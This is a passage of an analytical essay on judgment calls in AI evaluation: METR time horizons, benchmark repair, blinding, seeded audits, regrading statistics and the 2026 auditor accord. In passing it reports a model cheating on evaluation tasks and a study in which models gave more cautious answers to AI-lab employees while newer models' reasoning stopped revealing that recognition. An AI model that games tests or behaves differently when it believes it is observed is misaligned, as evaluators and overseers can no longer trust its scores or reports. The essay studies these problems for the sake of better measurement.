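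Many other judgment calls nearly cancel out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the estimates of how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the doubling time.

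The rule for scoring cheating also changes the ranking. Under the standard rule, Sol's 11.3 hours put it slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12, and behind Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 or more. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes Sol as roughly on par with Opus. If cheating counts as success, Sol is far ahead of both. The order of Sol and Opus under the standard rule is very uncertain, because Sol's interval runs from 5 to 40 hours and Opus's from 5.3 to 66.

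Whether a forecast looks too high or too low can also depend on the rule. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, she already considered this forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If Sol's result alone had decided the matter, she would have looked too optimistic about AI progress under the standard rule, which put the result below her central range, and too cautious under either alternative, which put it above. In fact, Mythos Preview's result had already passed 15 hours.

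### A correction and a late warning

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculation of time horizons. The fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, which passes most of the shorter tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated time horizon was too high. METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

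This looks like an honest correction, because METR applied it to every model and it made the most recent and newsworthy results less impressive. But it also changed the trend. If the latest model loses 20% and an early one loses nothing, the growth between them shrinks by about a third of a doubling, or a little over two months of progress at METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months.

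The same post describes other reasonable choices. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes with the standard method. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private would have lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Capping the length of every task at eight hours would have lowered recent models' figures by 10% to 15%, and other kinds of curve would have lowered them by up to 35%. Oddly, when METR changed every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its record had only improved. Without the occasional failure on an easy task, the curve could be steeper, so it fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

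An analyst who chose among these methods after seeing the results could justify almost any figure from 7 hours to 12. METR kept its standard method and also published the results from the others, most of which were lower, so readers can see how much the figure depends on the method.

METR had good reason to warn that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, although the timing looks suspicious. It added the warning to its website on 8 May 2026, the same day that it added Mythos Preview, the first model to reach that range, and it probably wouldn't have done so that day if Mythos had scored 12 hours. But the warning was needed because METR lacked long tasks, which affects every developer's models equally, and Cotra had already written in March that METR's tests could hardly distinguish the best models. The problem remained in November, when METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model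 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### The risk category that OpenAI removed

OpenAI clearly changed its rules in 2025 when it decided to stop rating persuasion risk. It said it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating misuse.

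A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI removed the persuasion category to keep it from blocking a release. OpenAI had rated several of its models "medium" for persuasion, one level below "high", and the old framework did not allow it to release a model that still rated "high" after safeguards. The reversal test is to ask whether OpenAI would have removed the category if its models had been rated "low" and unlikely to rise. It might have, because persuasion is hard to measure and did not fit well beside weapons and hacking, but outsiders have no way to find out. OpenAI could have avoided the suspicion by publishing a final persuasion rating under the old rules before retiring them.

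The change also left the survey's public forecasting question about the persuasion rating without an answer, so the resolvers annulled it. A ruling of "No" would have been literally defensible because the rating never rose, but it would have rewarded forecasters for the scale's disappearance, which few of them had predicted.

The related question on chemical and biological weapons, which the resolvers first said they would annul and later resolved "Yes", is a better subject for the reversal test. The test here is whether anyone would have reopened the question to rule "No" if newer models had clearly fallen short of the old "high" rating. Leaving the annulment in place would have been easier. Reopening questions only for a "Yes" creates the problem that Metaculus warns about, a question with no realistic way to resolve "No". The median forecaster, at 30%, could then get a Brier score of 0.49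 from a "Yes" but would have no chance of getting 0.09 from a "No". There is no evidence that the resolvers intended this, and they may well have been willing to rule either way.

### A bet on image generators

In June 2022 Scott Alexander of *Mantic Monday* bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon follow complicated instructions. They agreed on five prompts, including one for an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. In June 2025 they would give each prompt to the best available model and generate ten images. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, one of the ten images got every detail right. They also named a judge, the writer Gwern Branwen, in case they disagreed.

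Three months later, Alexander announced that he had already won, with images from Google's Imagen. Imagen didn't generate images of people, so he had asked for robots instead. Many readers objected that the pictures still had mistakes. The data-labelling company Surge AI then had its workers assess the images, and they decided against him. Alexander agreed to wait for the original deadline.

Replacing people with robots was a fairly sensible clarification, because the bet was about combining objects correctly and neither side had foreseen that a model would not draw humans. The early declaration is harder to defend, because an early test could win Alexander the bet but not lose it. If Imagen's pictures had been terrible, he would have waited for a better model instead of paying Vitor in September 2022.

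That kind of asymmetry matters even if each test is fairly strict. Suppose a model that doesn't deserve to pass has a 10% chance of passing because of a generous verdict. If someone runs up to ten independent tests before the deadline and stops at the first pass, the chance of an undeserved pass is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, compared with 10% for a single test on an agreed date.

In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o produced much better images, and Branwen ruled that Alexander had won. This doesn't make the 2022 verdict correct, because the criteria required every detail to be right. Alexander had been right about where the technology was going, and the bet had allowed three years, but a forecaster who had predicted failure in 2022 and success by 2025 would have deserved credit for both predictions.

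### Repairing a benchmark without losing the trend

Flawed benchmarks are a harder case, because fixing them is clearly right but makes new scores incomparable with old ones. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 questions have a wrong answer in the key that no model ever matches. An old model that answers half of the 80 sound questions correctly scores 40%, and a new model that answers 90% of them correctly scores 72%. Deleting the faulty questions raises those scores to 50% and 90%.

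| | Original benchmark | Repaired benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% |
| New model | 72% | 90% |
| Gain | 32 points | 40 points |

Either column gives a fair comparison between the models, although the repaired one is closer to what the benchmark was meant to measure. Comparing the old model's published 40% with the new model's 90% overstates the improvement, because ten points of the 50-point gain come from the repair.

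The obvious solution is to rerun the old models, or at least rescore their saved answers. METR did something similar when it released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. It published new time horizons for models going back to GPT-4 and kept the original series on its website for comparison. Rerunning or rescoring isn't always possible, because companies withdraw old models and researchers often discard individual answers.

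Repairing a benchmark can change the trend it shows, even with good records. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the new version, gives METR's old estimate as a doubling of time horizons every seven months, or a little more than threefold growth a year. It puts the current rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The two rates cover different periods, so much of the difference may come from faster progress. But the original tests also had very few tasks in the range that separated the best models. *How to game the METR plot* counted only six tasks between two and four hours for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly from cybersecurity contests. Adding tasks in such a range can reveal progress, or a lack of it, that the old version couldn't detect.

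People also tend to correct answer keys only after a disappointing score. The audit of the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, for example, covered only questions on which a model had been marked wrong. Strictly speaking, this fails the reversal test, but that is not a good reason to keep wrong answers in the key.

A forecast made before a repair should be resolved by the original version of the benchmark, even if everyone now knows it is faulty, because forecasters could not have known which questions would later be removed. Someone who had predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would score 50% on those physics questions would be nearly right by the original version (47.3%) and badly wrong by the repaired one (78.7%). The repaired score is the better guide to what the model can do, but a resolver who uses it because it seems more accurate is scoring the forecast on a different question from the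 one the forecaster was asked.

Retiring a benchmark causes a worse version of the same problem. OpenAI recommended a different coding benchmark because of what its audit of SWE-bench Verified found, so developers had less reason to keep reporting scores on the old one. A forecast of the top score on a retired benchmark may turn out too high simply because nobody has run the latest models on it.

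### Moving the goalposts

AI sceptics are often accused of moving the goalposts by saying that AI can't really think until it can do some task, then deciding, once an AI does it, that the task never required much thought. Someone who can always change the criterion never has to admit a mistake. The accusation has force because AI has met many such criteria, often sooner than most forecasters expected. One example is the olympiad gold medal, to which Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance.

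Sceptics can reply, sometimes correctly, that the early criteria were poor proxies. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, mostly by searching enormous numbers of positions, and could do nothing but play chess. That evidence justified giving up chess as a test of general intelligence.

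A similar reply applies to time horizons, and METR itself has supplied much of the argument. It warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate every job. The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who set the human times had little background in the projects. Agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole. In another post (METR, 2026), one of the original work's main authors complains that many readers overstate both how precise the measurements are and what they imply, but still believes the core results.

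Human time may not be a consistent scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A chart that spaces tenfold increases equally therefore makes some of the early growth in time horizons look harder to achieve than it was, and makes the later growth, from half an hour to many hours, look less impressive than it was.

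The reversal test works on sceptics too. If an AI had failed the task, would they have treated the failure as evidence of its limits? If so, they can't dismiss a success as meaningless. The reason is mathematical. Let $A$ be the claim that AI has some general ability, and let $s$ be the probability that it passes the test. Then

$$P(A) = s\,P(A \mid \text{pass}) + (1-s)\,P(A \mid \text{fail})$$

Suppose a sceptic gives $A$ a 40% chance and thinks the AI is as likely to pass as to fail. If a failure would lower the 40% to 20%, a pass has to raise it to 60%. But if the sceptic was already 90% sure that the AI would pass, and a failure would have lowered the 40% to 10%, a pass only has to raise it to about 43%. A sceptic can therefore remain almost unmoved by a success only if they expected it. A sceptic who confidently predicted failure has to change their mind by much more.

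Whether the AI met the criterion is a separate question from what that implies. A sceptic who says that an AI reached gold-medal level but that olympiad problems are a poor guide to mathematical research accepts the verdict but disputes its significance. One who expected the AI to fail, and who says only afterwards that a "gold medal" requires an official ceremony, is rereading the criterion. Enthusiasts also reread criteria. Ray Kurzweil counted phones in people's pockets as computers embedded in clothing, and Alexander accepted images that other people thought were wrong.

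Someone who drops a poor proxy can answer the charge of changing criteria after the result by naming a replacement before the next result comes in and leaving the old prediction on the record as wrong. Cotra did the latter in March 2026, ten months before her forecast was due. She thought METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was too noisy to take literally, and she could have cited that to withhold judgment, but she wrote that the forecast had been too conservative.

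## Auditing practices and what they achieve

Many disputed verdicts arose from cases that nobody had considered until money or a reputation depended on the verdict. Question writers and benchmark designers can look for such cases before they know which interpretation would favor them.

### Before anyone knows the result

One way to do this is to invent awkward outcomes and ask two people to give verdicts on them separately. Suppose a question asks whether any model will score above 50% on some benchmark by 31 December. The two readers might get these cases:

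- A model scores 52% with web search and 47% without it.
- A developer runs the test on 30 December and publishes the score on 3 January.
- The leaderboard shows 51% at the deadline, and its maintainers correct this to 49% a week later.
- The maintainers withdraw the benchmark in October.

If the readers disagree about a case, the criteria need another rule. The exercise might take an hour, and it can't hurt forecasters because nobody has made a forecast yet. It won't help with cases nobody imagines. For example, when Scott Alexander bet on image generators, neither side foresaw a model that wouldn't draw people.

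The case in which a source publishes nothing is always worth including. The expert who checked 100 machine-written questions for Bosse and colleagues annulled three, all of which lacked data. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one set of figures. For the other two, the sources that the criteria allowed had never published the required figure. Naming a fallback source might have made those two resolvable, but probably not the shutdown question, since nobody else was likely to have collected the government's figures.

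Strict screening can also favor questions that are easy to resolve but uninteresting. Experts classed 16.8% of the questions that passed Bosse and colleagues' filters as resolvable but trivial or uninteresting. The easiest questions to resolve are often about a number in an official table, and people may learn little from the answer.

Someone has to decide the cases that the rules don't cover. The question's author can name that person in the criteria, as in Alexander's bet, so that neither side can pick a sympathetic judge later. Forecasters then have to guess the judge's standards, but the author can reduce the guesswork by publishing the judge's rulings on the invented cases. A question that runs for years also needs a substitute judge.

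Benchmark designers can fix their scoring rules before they see any scores, which makes it harder to choose a rule that suits the result. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues froze MA-Bench's rubrics, point values and model grader before they graded any of the benchmark's briefs. They also set two conditions that a grader had to meet:

- Its kappa with the majority of four military planners had to be at least as high as the planners' average kappa with one another. GPT-5.6 met this condition.
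- Its F1 score on failed requirements had to reach 0.80. F1 combines the share of real failures that the grader finds with the share of its flags that are right. GPT-5.6 scored 0.82.

The researchers also recorded a hash of each document, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The grading program checked every hash before it started and saved the codes with the results. This protects against someone quietly swapping a document, but record-keeping can't show that the rules were sensible, for example that MA-Bench is right to give nine points for a critical requirement and five for an important one.

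### Hiding whose work it is

Blinding means withholding from graders information that could sway their verdict but isn't relevant to it, such as which company made the model. Removing names takes almost no effort. The best evidence on whether blinding works comes from medicine.

In a trial testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks, doctors at each hospital send records of suspected heart attacks to an endpoint committee, a panel of specialists who don't treat the patients. Staff first remove anything that reveals who got the drug. Two specialists then usually judge each case separately against a written definition, and a third specialist or the full committee settles any disagreement.

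These committees seem to make surprisingly little difference to a trial's result. *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment on treatment effect estimates* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 47 trials with about 275,000 patients. It compared the treatment effect based on the committee's verdicts with the effect based on the onsite assessors' verdicts. The ratio of the two effects was 1.00 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 1.04. The committee could still have changed the conclusion in a few trials.

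Blinding matters because assessors who know which treatment a patient received may judge outcomes with bias. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) examined 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcomes. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. Misjudging about 3% of patients was typically enough to do this, because the mistakes tended to favour the same side.

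Independent regrading can also confirm a disputed result. In RECORD, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, doctors and patients knew who was taking the drug, and a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration criticised how the trial had handled its cases. The agency required the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, to have outside experts judge the cases again. The experts, a team at Duke University, reached much the same result as the original trial, and in 2013 the agency lifted most of its restrictions on the drug.

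The review of 47 trials doesn't show that AI evaluators can do without adjudication. In those trials, randomisation makes the two groups of patients similar and the local doctors often don't know who got the drug, so wrong diagnoses are about equally common in both groups. Li's study of coding agents found that wrong verdicts were much more common for stronger agents, which distorts comparisons between agents. Benchmarks also publish absolute scores. Rejecting a fifth of the reported heart attacks in both groups would leave a drug's relative effect unchanged, but rejecting a fifth of a model's passes would lower a score of 50% to 40%.

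Blinding is also harder with AI outputs than with medical records. Graders can recognise a model by its style, as OpenAI found with GDPval, and rewriting every output in a neutral style could introduce mistakes or hide differences in quality. A resolver has to know what happened, but doesn't need to know the market price or who has bet on what.

### Second opinions and planted answers

A second grader catches mistakes that only one person or model would make. Suppose each grader is wrong about 10% of pass/fail verdicts, and their mistakes are unrelated. If two graders judge every answer and a third decides when they disagree, the error rate falls to 2.8%. A majority vote of three graders has the same error rate, but it takes 3 gradings per answer instead of an average of 2.18.

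If two graders make all the same mistakes, they never disagree, so nobody calls in a third to break the tie. When a tiebreaker changes verdicts, the changes alone don't show that the verdicts improved. In Bosse and colleagues' system, the tiebreaker overruled the majority in about a quarter of the disputes where there was a majority, and only a comparison with human judgments could show which side was right.

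Evaluators can find mistakes that graders share only if they already know the correct verdicts. They can mix in seeded items, which are outputs they know to be good or bad, and check how the graders judge them. METR did this when it gave maintainers code changes that their projects had already accepted. Kezendirane's scripted cheating served as a set of known bad outputs, and it showed that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed one kind of cheating every time.

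The seeds should include both good and bad examples. A check with only good seeds would have made AICET's 14 model graders look excellent, because they passed nearly everything. Of the 14, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback on student programs, 53.5%, but it also passed the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. AICET found that a model's general ranking did not predict how well it graded, so a developer who chooses the strongest model still needs to run the check.

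A few dozen seeds give only a rough estimate of how often a grader catches bad answers. If it catches 45 of 50 bad seeds, its true rate could be from about 78% to 97%. Seeds can also be too easy, because people often make them by damaging a good answer, and a capable model's mistakes are harder to spot. Real outputs that people have already graded are more realistic but take longer to produce; AICET's human labels took six to seven minutes each. But developers can reuse the graded outputs, and rerunning the same seeds every month would show whether a company had updated the grading model without changing its name.

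Using graders from several developers is meant to keep one model's biases from deciding a ranking. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models compare one another's answers to 500 prompts. GLM-4-Flash rated its own answers 90% higher than the other graders did, while GPT-4o rated its own 38% lower. The researchers then trained a small network to pull each grader's ratings towards the group's average. On a separate set of 100 prompts, the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

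The graders also agreed much more with one another afterwards, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had trained the network to produce agreement. The correlation with people is better evidence, although the ten models are now well behind the best models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most graders prefer wordy answers, the graders' average will too, and that an unusually good grader may get slightly worse when pulled towards the others.

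### An audit of 1,000 verdicts

People can check the grading by regrading some of the answers. Suppose a model grader has marked 1,000 answers and passed 700. Unknown to the evaluators, it wrongly passed 60 answers and wrongly failed 20, so the true score is 66% instead of 70%.

An auditor regrades a random sample, ideally without seeing the original verdicts, and uses the errors found to correct the score, as in prediction-powered inference. A sample of 200 would contain on average 12 false passes and 4 false fails, so the auditor subtracts the difference, 8/200 or 4 points, which lowers the score from 70% to 66%.

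Let $N$ be the number of answers, $n$ the number regraded, and $f_p$ and $f_f$ the false passes and false fails as shares of all the answers. The 95% margin of error is then approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{f_p+f_f-(f_p-f_f)^2}{n}\times\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

The table shows what auditing different samples would achieve. The hours are based on 13 minutes per answer, the average time Bosse and colleagues' expert needed per forecasting question.

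| Answers regraded | Hours of work | Margin on the corrected score | Margin using only the human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | ±7.6 points | ±12.8 points |
| 100 | 22 | ±5.2 points | ±8.8 points |
| 200 | 43 | ±3.5 points | ±5.9 points |
| 400 | 87 | ±2.1 points | ±3.6 points |

Regrading about 200 items seems reasonable. It takes one person roughly a working week, and the corrected score is usually accurate enough to show that 70% was too high. Regrading another 200 doubles the work and narrows the margin of error by only 1.4 points. With 50, the auditor would expect to find only four mistakes, so even the margin of error is unreliable.

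These margins apply to a single model's score. If an auditor regrades 200 answers from each of two similar models, the margin on the difference between their scores is about ±4.9 points. That is too wide to confirm a three-point lead, and many announcements depend on leads of that size.

Suppose the developer checks all 300 failures and none of the passes. This takes 65 hours, more than checking the random sample of 200. The developer finds the 20 false fails and raises the score from 70% to 72%, further from the true 66%. Rechecking a failure can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. Checking only the passes would bias the score downward and give 64%.

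Surprising results are also worth checking, since mistakes are probably more common among them. This doesn't bias the score if people treat those results separately from the rest. Suppose a second model grader disagrees with the original on 100 of the 1,000 answers, and those 100 contain 50 of the 80 mistakes. People regrade all 100, plus a random 100 of the other 900. They correct any mistakes in the disputed verdicts directly, and use the random sample only to estimate the mistakes among the other 900. This reduces the margin of error from ±3.5 to about ±3.0 points with the same number of regraded answers, 200. The gain would be smaller if the second grader made the same mistakes as the original, but the random sample would still catch some of them.

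All of this assumes that the auditor's verdicts are correct. In HealthBench, where physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of verdicts, a single auditor's corrections would partly reflect their own strictness. A second person regrading the same sample would double the hours but show how much of the correction depends on who did the regrading.

### Publishing the verdicts and the rules

An evaluator who releases every verdict and transcript lets other people do the audit. The main burden is preparing and hosting the files. For instance, Fithian could reanalyse METR's time horizons because results for individual tasks were available. Readers can also find mistakes in single verdicts, though they will mostly look at results they dislike, so the errors they report aren't a random sample.

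Publishing item-level results also lets readers apply a different grading rule. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine of its MA-Bench briefs, covering two of the ten invented crises. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded the fragments as delivered, because a planning system that declines two crises in ten has a limitation. Without those nine briefs, Fable would score 0.510, about level with Claude Opus 5's 0.514. An army choosing a planning tool should probably count the fragments, while a researcher measuring how well the model reasons about a crisis should leave them out.

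Reporting both figures takes little extra work and exposes a hidden judgment call. Evaluators can't report every combination, because five yes-or-no choices produce 32 scores, and a reader could pick a favourite from those too. It is better to name one main rule in advance and report the alternatives that would change the conclusion, as METR did with the three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A dated log of changes helps readers compare scores from different months. Each entry should give the old and new wording, the reason for the change, the scores it affects, and whether the person making it had already seen results. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report that, between the trial with planners and the final version, they restored one item, reworded five and corrected 13 that pointed the wrong way, in total about 1.5% of the 1,257 requirements. Because they disclosed these changes, readers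 know that GPT-5.6's agreement with the planners was measured on a slightly different rubric from the one used for the published scores. But a log includes only the changes people admit to making, and an evaluator can reinterpret a rule without changing its wording.

### Appeals, evaluators and reporting standards

Appeals on forecasting platforms are a kind of one-sided audit, because the people who appeal are usually those who lost. A wrong verdict on a small market may never be reviewed.

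A platform could measure its error rate by having someone re-resolve a random sample of 100 questions each month without seeing the original verdicts. This would take about 22 hours a month. After a year, a measured error rate of 4% would have a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. The platform could also compare error rates for sports, politics and AI, although it would need to sample categories with few questions more heavily.

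Outside evaluators can check things that forecasters and readers can't access, but no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They would have about as much access as the companies' own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

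Critics objected to both parts of the proposal. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called working alongside the staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expected redaction decisions to be commercial and political. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argued that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because even a million files can be useless.

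An audit of verdicts needs less access than an audit of a whole company. An auditor with the criteria, the outputs and a complete list of runs could regrade a random sample off-site, without getting to know the staff. But Chiodo's point applies to the list's completeness, because an auditor might learn about unreported test runs only by talking to the engineers who did them.

Even if every answer is graded correctly, a score can be a poor guide to what ordinary users get, because a model may behave differently outside the test. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, that kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to employees of AI labs. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no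 longer does.

Government evaluators don't depend on developers for money, but they can come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This doesn't show that anyone has altered a verdict, but an administration that has praised a company's safety commitments has a stake in what evaluators say about that company's models.

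Reporting standards such as STREAM, which covers chemical and biological evaluations, make it easier to spot missing information about graders. They don't improve the grading itself, and a developer could comply by reporting a grader with a kappa of 0.2. An auditor also has to check that what the developer reports is true.

### The auditors that six companies have agreed to hire

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that companies should have: internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent board members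 who oversee the rest.

The accord gave no dates, but in December the White House announced some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

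None of these commitments mentions graders, answer keys or benchmark scores. The accord covers safety controls, so auditors probably won't check a company's published scores in mathematics or coding. They may check how safety evaluations are graded, because a company can hardly monitor dangerous capabilities unless a person or program judges whether a model showed them.

How closely auditors look will depend on what counts as a "working" control. Suppose a company promises to add safeguards if a model passes a certain test of biological knowledge. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the test, recorded the score and held the required meeting. But if the model grader had missed most of the dangerous answers, the control would still have failed, and the auditor could discover this only by regrading some answers or planting answers whose correct grades were already known. The published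 commitments allow the auditor to check the grading in these ways or to confirm only that the company followed the procedure.

The accord requires companies to hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors would presumably check, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord isn't legally binding, although Trump called it morally binding, according to Mascellino.

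Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord's biggest gap is that it doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then report favourably on them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai's own firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. The criticism is still fair, because two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits.

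Her remedies include disclosing business relationships before the work begins, using defined criteria, and having someone independent review the audit's quality. For grading, it would also help to require auditors to report how many verdicts they regraded, how they chose them, and how many they would change. Readers could then tell whether an audit checked the grading itself or only the paperwork.

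### Cost and secrecy

The most common objection to audits is their cost. Desai warns that smaller developers may be unable to afford them, and Krywko quotes Chiodo's view that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Skilled judges are expensive too. Each comparison in GDPval took more than an hour, so regrading 200 would take over 200 hours.

The cost of regrading hardly depends on the size of the benchmark. In the earlier example, a sample of 200 from 1,000 answers gave a margin of ±3.5 points, and the same sample size from 100,000 answers would give ±3.9. A company that can afford to run a model on 100,000 tasks can normally afford to have someone check 200 of the results. A small developer could regrade 50, which would at least reveal a grader that passes nearly everything, and save larger audits for scores that affect a release or a contract.

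The objection is stronger for expert work, where a few hundred verdicts may cost more than the rest of the evaluation. Evaluators can still spend the money where an audit is most likely to change a decision. If a safety rule takes effect at a score of 60%, a rough audit is enough for a model that scores 20%, but a week of an expert's time could change the decision for one that scores 58%.

Publishing test items and answer keys lets others check them, but developers may then train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores may reflect memory. No text from MA-Bench's documents or rubrics was on the public internet when the researchers tested the models, so those models couldn't have memorised it. The researchers then released the documents, rubrics and graded briefs so that others could check their work, and developers may well train future models on them.

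This is a good argument against publishing everything immediately, but a weak one against audits, because an auditor can see items that the public can't. Evaluators can also publish a random tenth of the items with their verdicts and replace them in the next version. If they publish hashes of the rest, anyone can check that those items are unaltered when they are eventually released. Whoever sees the private items has to keep them confidential and should not be building a model that will take the test.

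CritPt's official answers are private, and outside physicists who graded GPT-5.6 Sol against their own answers gave it a score about 50 points higher than the published one. CritPt's owners could let two independent physicists compare the two sets of answers under a confidentiality agreement and report how many of the official ones are wrong. That would settle most of the dispute without making any official answer public.
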